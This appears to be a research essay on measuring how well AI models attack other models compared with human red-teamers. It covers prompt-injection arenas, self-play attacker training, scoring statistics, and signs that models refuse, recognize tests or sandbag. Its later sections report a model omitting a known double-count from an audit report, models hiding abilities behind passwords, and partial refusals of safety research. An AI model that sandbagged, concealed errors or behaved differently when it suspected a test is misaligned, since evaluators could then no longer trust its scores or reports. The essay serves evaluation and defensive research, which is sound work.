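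| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena | Competition participants, or GPT-Red | Software inserted the text | Both could try drafts on the target; GPT-Red had also trained on similar work | GPT-Red 84%; people 13%, probably an average over individual attacks |

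## How do budgets, pooling and scoring change the comparison?

In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, any one of many participants could break a scenario, while the automated search had a single start and had to recover within the same run if its early drafts failed. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that more parallel attempts would make better use of a larger budget. A pool of people and a single automated run are therefore different attackers, even if they send the target the same number of messages.

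### What pooling does by itself

Suppose each person has a chance p of breaking a scenario, independently of everyone else. One person fails with probability 1 − p, and all n people fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one person succeeds 39.5% of the time in a group of 50 and 99.3% of the time in a group of 500, even though the larger group is no more skilled. A single automated run with the same 1% chance would match the average participant but look much weaker than either group, while 500 independent runs would do as well as the 500 people.

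Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two automated jailbreaks. Its researchers sampled 392 responses to each harmful request for their own method and picked the most promising, which gave a success rate of 89%. They allowed the rival method one response per request, and it scored 31%. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and at least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

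Real attempts don't fit the formula neatly, partly because scenarios differ in difficulty. If each person has a 2% chance in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average is still 1%, but 500 people will break only about half the scenarios. Differences in skill can instead raise the group's success rate. If one person in a group of 50 has a 50% chance and the others have none, the average is again 1%, but the group succeeds 50% of the time instead of 39.5%.

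Attempts also aren't independent, because people reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant in the prompt injection arena had succeeded 63 times with nearly identical attacks, across 21 scenarios and 9 models, so those successes are closer to one good idea than to 63 separate ones.

The arena's results for Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, show how far off the formula can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, about 324 per scenario, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, equally likely to succeed and evenly spread, participants should have broken about 30 of the scenarios (80%), but they broke only 13. They may have neglected some scenarios, but it also seems likely that many were almost impossible to break while a few were broken repeatedly.

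An automated attacker can be designed so that each attempt depends on earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, so that it saw each response before writing the next draft. The sequential attacker succeeded in more scenarios, especially with larger budgets. A budget of 800 queries could mean one long run, eight runs of 100 or 800 independent attempts, and these may produce quite different scores.

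### Attempts, scenarios and the best of many

Studies can score the same attacks in at least three ways. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. Success per scenario, as I use it here, is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's one final attack works. Best-of-many is the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts works.

Suppose attackers A and B each make ten attempts at each of ten scenarios. A has a trick that works every time in four scenarios and never in the others. B keeps experimenting, and two of its ten attempts work in each of nine scenarios. In six of those nine, the final attempt is one of the two that work.

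| Measure | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 40 of 100 (40%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Success per scenario (final attack) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Best-of-many (any of ten attempts) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

A's success rate per attempt is more than twice B's, but B succeeds at least once in more than twice as many scenarios. Which is more dangerous depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A model working against its operators may lose its chance after one failure, so its success rate per attempt matters a great deal. Someone who sends thousands of emails containing prompt injections loses little when most of them fail, so best-of-many scoring describes that threat better.

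The gap between two targets also depends on the measure. In the arena, attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, 17 times the rate for Opus 4.5. But participants broke all 37 scenarios when Gemini was the target, less than three times the 13 they broke when the target was Opus.

A change in the target's settings can raise one measure of attack success without changing another. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models' responses. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with the randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from almost zero to slightly higher, which makes a large difference over 49 tries.

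### How much can 29 scenarios show?

The human participants in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues together broke all 29 scenarios, but their true success rate could still be below 100%. Solving p^29 = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of p = 0.90, meaning that a crowd able to break only 90% of such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of breaking all 29. By the same reasoning, no successes in 29 scenarios would give an upper bound of about 10%, so a developer whose safeguards stopped every attack in a test of that size couldn't rule out that the attacker would succeed in about one scenario in ten.

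Scores in the middle of the range are even less certain. The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%), and a two-sided 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 49% to 85%. The best individual's 75% is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from these scenarios which of the two was stronger.

The crowd's lead over the search is better supported because both attacked the same scenarios. Their results differed on nine, and the crowd won all nine. If each side had been equally likely to win each of these, the crowd would have won all nine only once in 512 times. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of scenarios, but we can't infer from this what a second run of the search would have achieved.

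These calculations assume the 29 scenarios are independent draws from a wider set. But the scenarios combine a small number of office tasks with several models and defenses, so a weakness in one task could affect many of them. The bounds therefore probably understate the true uncertainty.

### How reliably does a successful attack work?

An attack that succeeds once may fail the next time, because most models vary their responses. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured this by sending each attack to the target 50 times. GPT-4o wrote 384 attacks, for a total of 19,200 tests, and also served as the target and the judge.

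They chose 384 attacks so that the margin of error on the overall success rate would be at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

With 29 attacks, the same formula gives a margin of about 18 points.

Many of the 384 attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. Trying each attack once doesn't separate the two groups well, because the result depends partly on chance. Averaging single tries also hides differences between attackers. If one attacker's attacks each work 20% of the time, and another attacker has one attack in five that always works and four that never do, both will average 20%, but only the second has an attack it can reliably reuse.

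Freenor and colleagues then used the success rates measured over repeated tries to improve the attacker's instructions. The improved attacker did better than one whose instructions they revised in the same way using single-try results, so the repeats supplied useful information. But they tested only one model and no human attacks.

Rerunning attacks matters in comparisons with people because a crowd has more chances to succeed by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the arena, some failed even against the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on the rerun was at least 50%. Counting only repeatable successes would probably lower the crowd's score more than the score of an automated attacker that had submitted one carefully tested attack.

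### Access, adaptation and effort

In OpenAI's copy of the arena, GPT-5.5's success rate rose considerably when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of calls to the testing tool, so access alone doesn't explain GPT-Red's 84%. But call counts may understate an attacker's access. In one example Wallace and colleagues published from a different kind of task, GPT-Red wrote a single script that sent the target 25 test messages. Its testing tool can also report how probable the target's words were, which gives an attacker more information than the response alone.

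An attacker that can't adapt is at a severe disadvantage. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded 5% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

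Replaying old human attacks understates people's ability by an amount that depends on which model the attacks were originally used against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the attacks in their collection came from the less robust models, so the collection is an easy test for a strong model.

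People also choose where to spend their time. GPT-5.1, the target in the 84% versus 13% result, entered the arena only in the second of its two main waves and received fewer attempts than the other models, so participants had less opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

Uneven effort across scenarios can reverse a ranking when attempts are pooled. Suppose a person makes 10 attempts at an easy scenario and 90 at a hard one, and succeeds five times in each. A model makes 50 attempts at each and succeeds 20 times in the easy one and twice in the hard one. The person has the higher success rate in both the easy scenario (50% to 40%) and the hard one (5.6% to 4%). Over all attempts, however, the person's rate is 10% and the model's is 22%, because the person made most of their attempts at the hard scenario. If each scenario gets equal weight, the person leads again, 28% to 22%.

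### Judges that make mistakes and attacks that break the rules

Many studies use a program or another model to decide whether an attack worked. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, then on average:

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly failures counted as successes on one system and mostly successes counted as failures on the other. The same can happen with two attackers if one writes text that provokes unusual responses that the judge misclassifies. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24%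 on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when ChatGPT was the judge.

False successes distort results most under best-of-many scoring. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failures, independently each time, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts has an 87% chance of at least one recorded success. Experiments with large budgets therefore need better judges or a manual check of each claimed success.

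Nasr and colleagues manually checked whether their automated attacks had exploited the scoring system, which would remove false successes. In the human competition, judges reviewed submissions that participants appealed, which would mainly recover missed successes. This difference may have slightly favored people in the comparison.

An attacker may also satisfy the scoring rule without doing what the test is meant to measure. Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defense. Wallace and colleagues found that their attacking models often exploited ambiguities in the target's instructions, so the grader would record violations that a person might not consider serious. Scores from human contests can also mislead, because some participants may use scripts to submit large numbers of automated attempts, which then count toward the "human"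 average.

Researchers also have to decide how to score invalid attacks. If 60 of 100 attacks break the rules and 20 of the other 40 succeed, the success rate is 20% if invalid attacks count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. An attacker that often breaks the rules will look much better under the second method.

### What a fair comparison should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what a success rate measures and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. For a comparison between people and models, I think the minimum is:

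- **Attackers:** how many people took part, how experienced they were, how many independent runs the model had, and who wrote the plans.
- **Budget:** all queries to the target, including drafts, along with the time and money each side spent.
- **Information:** what each attacker knew about the target and its defenses, what feedback it received, and whether it wrote its attacks for that target.
- **Counts:** attempts and successes for each attacker in each scenario, and whether the final attack worked, so that readers can calculate all three kinds of success rate.
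- **Pooling:** results for individual people and single runs as well as for groups, ideally at several group sizes and query budgets.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals, the variation between runs, and which scenarios share tasks or targets.
- **Reliability:** how often the successful attacks work when researchers repeat them without changes.
- **Scoring:** the judge's error rates for human and model attacks separately, and the number and treatment of invalid attacks.

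## How much of a gap closes when the model is better elicited?

Suppose testers compare people's attacks with a model's, improve the model's elicitation, and run the model again on the same targets. They can express the improvement as a share of the original gap:

recovered share = (M1 − M0) / (H − M0)

The share of the gap that closes is (M1 − M0) / (H − M0), where H is the human score, M0 is the model's first score, and M1 is its score after more elicitation. If people succeed in 60% of scenarios, and the model succeeds in 20% at first and 50% after more elicitation, the share is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75%.

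In this example, weak elicitation accounted for at least 30 points of the original 40-point gap. The other 10 may reflect a lack of ability, but M1 is only the best score the testers got with the methods they tried. Another team with better tools might get 58%. Part of the remaining gap may also exist because people had information that the model didn't.

The share can exceed 100% because H is the score of one group of people, not a limit on how well anyone can attack. If the model reached 70%, it would have recovered 125% of the gap. The share is negative if the new prompt or tools make the model worse.

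People may also do better with the extra attempts, feedback and time that elicitation often gives the model. If this raised the human score from 60% to 80%, the model's 30-point gain would close only half of a 60-point gap. The share of the gap closed is also sensitive to measurement error. If each of the three scores in the original example could be off by 5 points in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

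### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-Red

Few attack studies report a human score as well as model scores before and after better elicitation. Anthropic's LinuxArena tests measured how much its models improved with better instructions, but they had no human score. SEA has a human score and an initial model score, but no later one. OpenAI's prompt injection test comes closest, because Wallace and colleagues tested people, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on the same scenarios.

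| Attacker | What changed from the row above | Did the model itself change? | Result against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, writing a single attack | Starting point | No | Roughly matched people's 13% |
| GPT-5.5, with access to the target | It could test drafts and revise them | No | Significantly better |
| GPT-Red | Self-play training | Yes | 84% |

OpenAI began GPT-Red's training from GPT-5.5's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Access to the target did not change those weights, so the improvement it produced is elicitation in the ordinary sense. The improvement from self-play training is harder to classify because that training changed the weights.

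The recovered share is useless here because there was almost no gap to recover. GPT-Red's share would be 7,200% (72/1) if GPT-5.5 had started at 12%, one point below people, and −7,000% if it had started at 14%. It makes more sense to report the rise in success rate, which was about 71 percentage points over the two steps.

A different human score would have produced a real gap. The 13% is probably an average over individual attacks, whereas participants as a group broke roughly 70% of the arena's combinations of model and scenario. If they did equally well against GPT-5.1, the share of the gap closed would be (84 − 13) / (70 − 13), or about 125%. This calculation compares a crowd's many attempts with a single final attack from the model, so it is less favorable to the model than OpenAI's comparison was.

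The two steps also overlap. Wallace and colleagues found that when both models had the tool, GPT-Red tended to test more drafts than GPT-5.5 did. Training had partly taught GPT-Red to make fuller use of a tool that GPT-5.5 could also use. Prompting GPT-5.5 to keep testing might therefore have had some of the same effect, but it wouldn't have had all of it, because GPT-Red also did better with an equal number of tests.

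### How self-play training works

In self-play, an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. Each round starts by giving a defender an ordinary task and the attacker a goal and a place where it may insert text. Once the attacker submits a valid attack, the software inserts it and the defender continues its task.

The attacker then earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's work. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models so that they repeat what earned a reward. Once the defender learns to resist one approach, that approach no longer earns the attacker a reward, and the attacker has to find another.

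Wallace and colleagues studied this process in a smaller experiment with different models. The attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker improved generally and didn't just adapt to the latest defender.

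When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it had practiced on and did worse against others. An M1 measured against the practice defender can therefore overstate how much an attacker has improved.

This matters for the 84%. GPT-Red had not trained on the arena's scenarios or goals, but OpenAI had trained it against a range of earlier OpenAI models, and GPT-5.1 may have been one of them. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an unfamiliar system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals after practicing in a simulation. Neither people nor GPT-5.5 attempted this task, so the result can't show how much the training added.

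### Does the training reveal an ability or create one?

Self-play may bring out what GPT-5.5 could already do. Reinforcement learning can reward only attacks that the model produces, so GPT-5.5 must have been able to produce the first successful ones. Training may then have made rare successes common. If a model finds a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, it will almost always fail a single-attempt test, even though it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Training that raised the rate to one in two would look like a new ability on the single-attempt test.

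GPT-5.5's results on easier targets fit this reading. Wallace and colleagues had both models attempt ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, using the same scaffold. Each model could choose which scenario to try next and apply what it had learned from earlier attempts. On the easier scenarios, GPT-5.5 made about as much progress as GPT-Red.

On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This supports the other reading, that training created an ability. The order in which attacks appeared during training also supports it, since early attacks were simple and some of the stronger, more complex kinds emerged only later. Reinforcement learning can build on its own results, so each round of training may start from attacks that the original model would almost never have written. In its announcement, OpenAI also leans this way, referring to malicious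 capabilities that "we specifically train into GPT‑Red."

GPT-5.5's stall is suggestive but not conclusive, because the test had only ten scenarios and each model ran only three times. A model that carries its own lessons forward can also get stuck on a bad idea that a fresh start would avoid. A better test would give GPT-5.5 thousands of independent attempts at the hard scenarios. If a few worked, the ability was probably there in a weak form, but if none did, it would be more plausible that training had created it. Researchers could also check how quickly the gains arrived, since a large improvement after very little training suggests the model could nearly do the task already.

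The two readings may each be right about different scenarios. Either way, GPT-5.5's score with access to the target is a better guide than GPT-Red's score to what GPT-5.5 could do as deployed.

### An attacker that improves without training

In the training framework that He and colleagues built around SEA, the attacker's weights stay fixed. The attacker, GPT-5.4, starts with 48 model-written attack plans, half in Chinese and half in English. It carries out a plan against the defending model, Qwen3-8B, then revises the plan based on how the conversation went, up to five times per plan.

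The framework saves written lessons from these conversations, and GPT-5.4 consults them when it writes later plans and conducts later conversations. It retires a lesson after three failures in a row. Only the defender, Qwen3-8B, has its weights updated, through reinforcement learning on the same conversations. The cycle then repeats with the revised plans and the stronger defender.

Since GPT-5.4's weights never change, any improvement would count as elicitation. But the store gives the model a record of what worked against one particular defender, and no prompt could have drawn that information out of GPT-5.4 at the start.

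He et al. report no before-and-after success rate for the attacker. Instead, they removed parts of the framework, retrained Qwen3-8B, and tested it against human-written plans. A lower success rate for those plans means the defender learned more from its practice.

| Version of the training | Success rate of human-written plans afterward |
|---|---|
| Full framework | 40.0% |
| Attacker's instructions and stored experience don't improve | 47.5% |
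| Attack plans don't improve | 50.0% |
| Neither improves | 62.5% |
| Full framework with a smaller model as attacker | 52.5% |

These figures suggest that GPT-5.4's attacks became more useful as practice. But each figure comes from 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 points. The 7.5 points attributed to better instructions and experience amount to three tasks, about the variation that He and colleagues saw when they repeated experiments. The 22.5-point difference between the full framework and the version in which neither part improved amounts to nine tasks, and is less likely to be due to chance.

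Even a reliable difference would not show that the attacks succeeded more often, because a defender could learn more from a varied set of weak attacks than from one strong attack repeated many times.

The missing score, for GPT-5.4's revised plans against the original, untrained Qwen3-8B, would be easy to obtain. SEA's human-written plans led the best model-written ones against that model by 53 points, 84.3% to 31.3%, so a score of 57.8% would close half the gap. Researchers would also need to test plans that GPT-5.4 wrote in a single attempt, given the victim's profile, to separate the effect of practice from that of better information.

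### How far scaffolds move ordinary test scores

Tests of ordinary capabilities measure more cleanly what a scaffold adds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Each model attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor, and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a complete plan before acting.

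Changing the scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7 at the harder of two levels. The model answered 56% of questions correctly with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. If a person had scored 90% on the same questions, the change of scaffold alone would have closed 28 points of the 34-point gap, or 82%.

The 28-point difference probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. The simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparison measures structure and tools together. Starace also excluded attempts affected by a fault in how the provider's software handled web pages. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points. Excluding them makes sense for measuring ability and agrees with METR's advice on "spurious" failures, but it could inflate the more elaborate scaffolds' scores if the fault occurred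 mostly on hard questions.

The planner-actor-rater and plan-first scaffolds had identical tools, so the tools can't explain differences between their results. At the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 22.6% of questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold, about 23 points below its best result and clearly worse than with either alternative. More structure can therefore make a model look less capable, and a researcher who tried only the plan-first scaffold would have badly underestimated Haiku.

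Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. With the faulty attempts excluded, the difference between the best and worst scaffold was:

| Model | Easier level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The prediction held for the Claude models at the easier level but not at the harder one, and GPT-5.5's performance hardly depended on the scaffold. Researchers comparing human and model attackers therefore can't apply a standard correction for a weak scaffold. All the models also ran with their reasoning modes off, so even the best scores may be lower than the models could achieve.

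When a tool call failed partway through a question at the harder level, models using the simple loop still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater and 51% for the plan-first scaffold. This is relevant to long sabotage tasks, in which a model has to recover from its own mistakes. Starace had no firm explanation for the difference, but a similar effect in a control evaluation would make the model more likely to carry out a sound plan without improving its plans.

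Scaffolds don't have large effects on every test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 60,112 scored responses, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

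The third scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points, mainly because it split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and often dropped the multiple-choice options. In a separate comparison, Gringras found that asking the same questions with or without answer options could change scores by about 5 to 20 points. A scaffold can therefore change a score by changing the test, without bringing out more of the model's ability.

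Large effects in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that split questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Still, scaffolds mattered less on average than in the GAIA experiment, perhaps because a model can answer most of these questions without tools or many steps. A covert sabotage task is more like GAIA in that respect.

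### Lower bounds and outdated models

METR estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete. According to Starace, METR considers these estimates reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter work on the rest, so differences between the models' estimates may partly reflect differences in effort.

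If a model's attack score is a lower bound, the measured gap between people and the model is an upper bound on the real gap, but only if the human score shows the best that people can do. It rarely does, since participants in a three-week contest might do better with three months. The human score is therefore usually a lower bound too, so the measured gap can be too large or too small, and eliciting better performance from only one side doesn't show which.

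Another problem is that many academic papers test models that are already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers on AI in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, 4,766 of which had full text that the researchers could analyze. It compared each tested model with the strongest one at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median lag was 10.85 points, about 1.4 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

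Only 18.4% of the full-text papers state when their researchers ran the tests, which makes the lag harder to measure. If the auditors assumed a test took place later than it did, they compared the model with rivals that didn't exist at the time and overestimated the lag.

The lag depends on which model researchers chose, not on how well they used it, so it isn't an elicitation gap in the sense used here. An academic comparison between people and an old model with a plain prompt could understate how well current models attack, both because the model is old and because the prompt is plain. Better elicitation would recover only part of the difference, and the rest would require a newer model.

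*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small handicaps in elicitation could compound. If nine features of a test, such as its prompt, tools and scaffold, each preserved 95% of a model's performance, together they would preserve 0.95^9, or 63%. At 90% each, they would preserve 39%. This assumes that the features act independently, but extra reasoning time, for example, may make up for a simpler scaffold.

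Many papers omit the details readers need to judge such handicaps. Of 524 full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on. If a later study reports a higher score for the same model, readers of the other 413 can't tell whether the gain came from better elicitation or from turning on a reasoning mode that the first team had left off.

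## Could the model be refusing or holding back?

Better prompts, tools and practice only help a model that is trying. A capable model may also write weak attacks because it refuses, recognizes a test and behaves differently, or underperforms on purpose. If testers don't notice, they will mistake unwillingness for a lack of skill and overestimate human attackers' lead over the model.

These reasons can overlap, since a model might hold back only when it thinks someone is testing it. But they should leave different signs in the data:

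| Reason for weak attacks | What the transcripts would show | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines or leaves out the harmful part, mostly in the most sensitive scenarios | Using a version of the model without safety training |
| Test recognition | Sometimes a remark about being in a test, often nothing | Changing how realistic the scenario looks while keeping the task the same |
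| Deliberate underperformance | Complete, plausible attempts that fail | A little training on good examples |
| Lack of ability | Complete, plausible attempts that fail | Enough training to teach the skill |

Researchers have tried to tell deliberate underperformance from lack of ability by changing the model itself and seeing whether its score rises.

### Refusal

Dreadnode, the company behind the Crucible hacking challenges, built an AI agent that plans and runs attacks on other models after an operator describes a goal in plain language. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the company's 2026 paper on the agent, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the model driving the agent sometimes refused to assemble legitimate tests because it took the operator's goal to be harmful. Models with strong safety training did this on sensitive subjects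 such as self-harm. The researchers therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. One operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%.

That figure describes Kimi's attacks on a mid-sized open model from April 2025. It is not evidence of how well the models that refused could have attacked. A company that only wants its product tested can sensibly use a more willing model, but a control evaluation has to establish what one particular model could do.

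Testers who count refusals can put limits on how much those refusals lower the measured success rate. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 scenarios, attempts the other 60 and succeeds in 12. Its overall success rate is 12%, and its success rate when it tries is 12/60, or 20%. If it had attempted all 100, it would have succeeded in between 12 and 52. The 20% is a good estimate of its ability only if the scenarios it refused were about as hard as the rest.

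Partial refusals are harder to count because the model still produces some work, and a grader who sees only that work might easily mistake a partial refusal for a poor attempt. When AISI tested Claude Opus 5 before its release, the model never completely refused to help with AI safety research, but it partially refused 11.1% of the time, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. The partial refusal rate was 7.2% for Claude Mythos 5 and 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

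Evaluators can avoid much of the problem of refusal and holding back by testing a helpful-only model, which Anthropic defines as a version from the training process that has no safeguards. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself, the released model refused the tasks, so its results couldn't be used to measure its ability. The helpful-only version remained well below the skill needed for an autonomous campaign, which is evidence that the model's ability is limited.

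However, a helpful-only version is trained differently from the released model, which may affect its skill as well as its willingness. Only the developer of a closed model can supply a helpful-only version, so outside researchers may have to use whichever released model refuses least.

### Recognizing a test

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that a model might do worse on a dangerous-capability test it recognizes because a high score could lead the developer to scrutinize it more closely, retrain it or withdraw it. When the task is to write an attack, recognizing the test could also have the opposite effect, because a model may attack more readily if it believes no one will get hurt.

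Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. In AISI's main evaluation, which gave Opus 5 the chance to compromise safety research, the model raised the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. But when AISI asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for random guessing. AISI attributes the low rate of remarks to its more realistic scenarios, but warns that a model may be able to act on its suspicion without mentioning it.

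Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that it might be counting a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, while the tool's descriptions referred to a grader who might be lenient or not care. The prompt hadn't mentioned a grader, and the final report contained the double-counted total without the note. Anthropic used the tool mainly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model, so the example can't show how common this is.

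Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, are another way to check whether a model recognizes a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes that could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also used them to uncover sandbagging on a test of hazardous knowledge.

A model may recognize a test and still attack at full strength. To find out whether recognizing the test weakened the attack, testers would need to give the model the same task in a more realistic setting and compare the scores. This is difficult in tests such as SHADE-Arena, where the model is openly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. That instruction gives any model that can recognize tests good reason to suspect one, however realistic the rest of the scenario is.

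### Hiding an ability and recovering it

To check whether a method can reveal a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) created such models by training a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could then measure how much of the resulting performance gap a method recovered without the password.

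They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt could bring it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. For attacks, a prompt that lists promising tactics comes close to supplying the ability.

Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model little. Fine-tuning on some problems also unlocked the model's abilities on others, including abilities the researchers had locked with a different password.

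Fine-tuning on examples worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them closely, and adding more of the same examples didn't help. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but didn't reach their full ability. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognize good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, unless the examples were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples.

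A model that holds back is a problem for comparisons between human and model attackers. Successful human-crafted attacks are the obvious examples to train the model on. If the model is secretly much better than the people who wrote them, this training may raise its performance only somewhat above theirs. The testers would see the gap close and might conclude that they had found the model's limit.

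In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried a method that needs no examples. They made random changes to a model's weights, which may disrupt the tendency to underperform before damaging the ability itself. When Mistral 7B was told to do badly on a hazardous-knowledge test, the best altered version scored about 2.5 times as high as the unaltered model. With ordinary instructions, the best altered version gained only about 5%.

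A later test on two models trained to underperform found a much weaker effect. Adding noise to their weights raised their scores by an average of 9% on tasks where they were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't. Differences this small would be almost impossible to interpret for attacks with low success rates. If a model succeeds in one of 24 scenarios before the noise is added, one extra success by chance afterward would double its score.

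### The auditing games

That later test was part of a larger exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI tested whether investigators could spot a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, password-locking some of them to make them underperform. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. Some of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to penalize the blue team for being too suspicious.

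The exercise involved ten models, five in a trial game and five in the final. The trial models were simple. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and cleared all three honest models. The final game had two phases. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. At the end of each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging:

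| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
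| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, and partly for the wrong reason. It was most suspicious of Oak's answers on a reasoning test where Oak wasn't sandbagging. It also declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple, scoring two out of five, when calling every model honest would have scored three.

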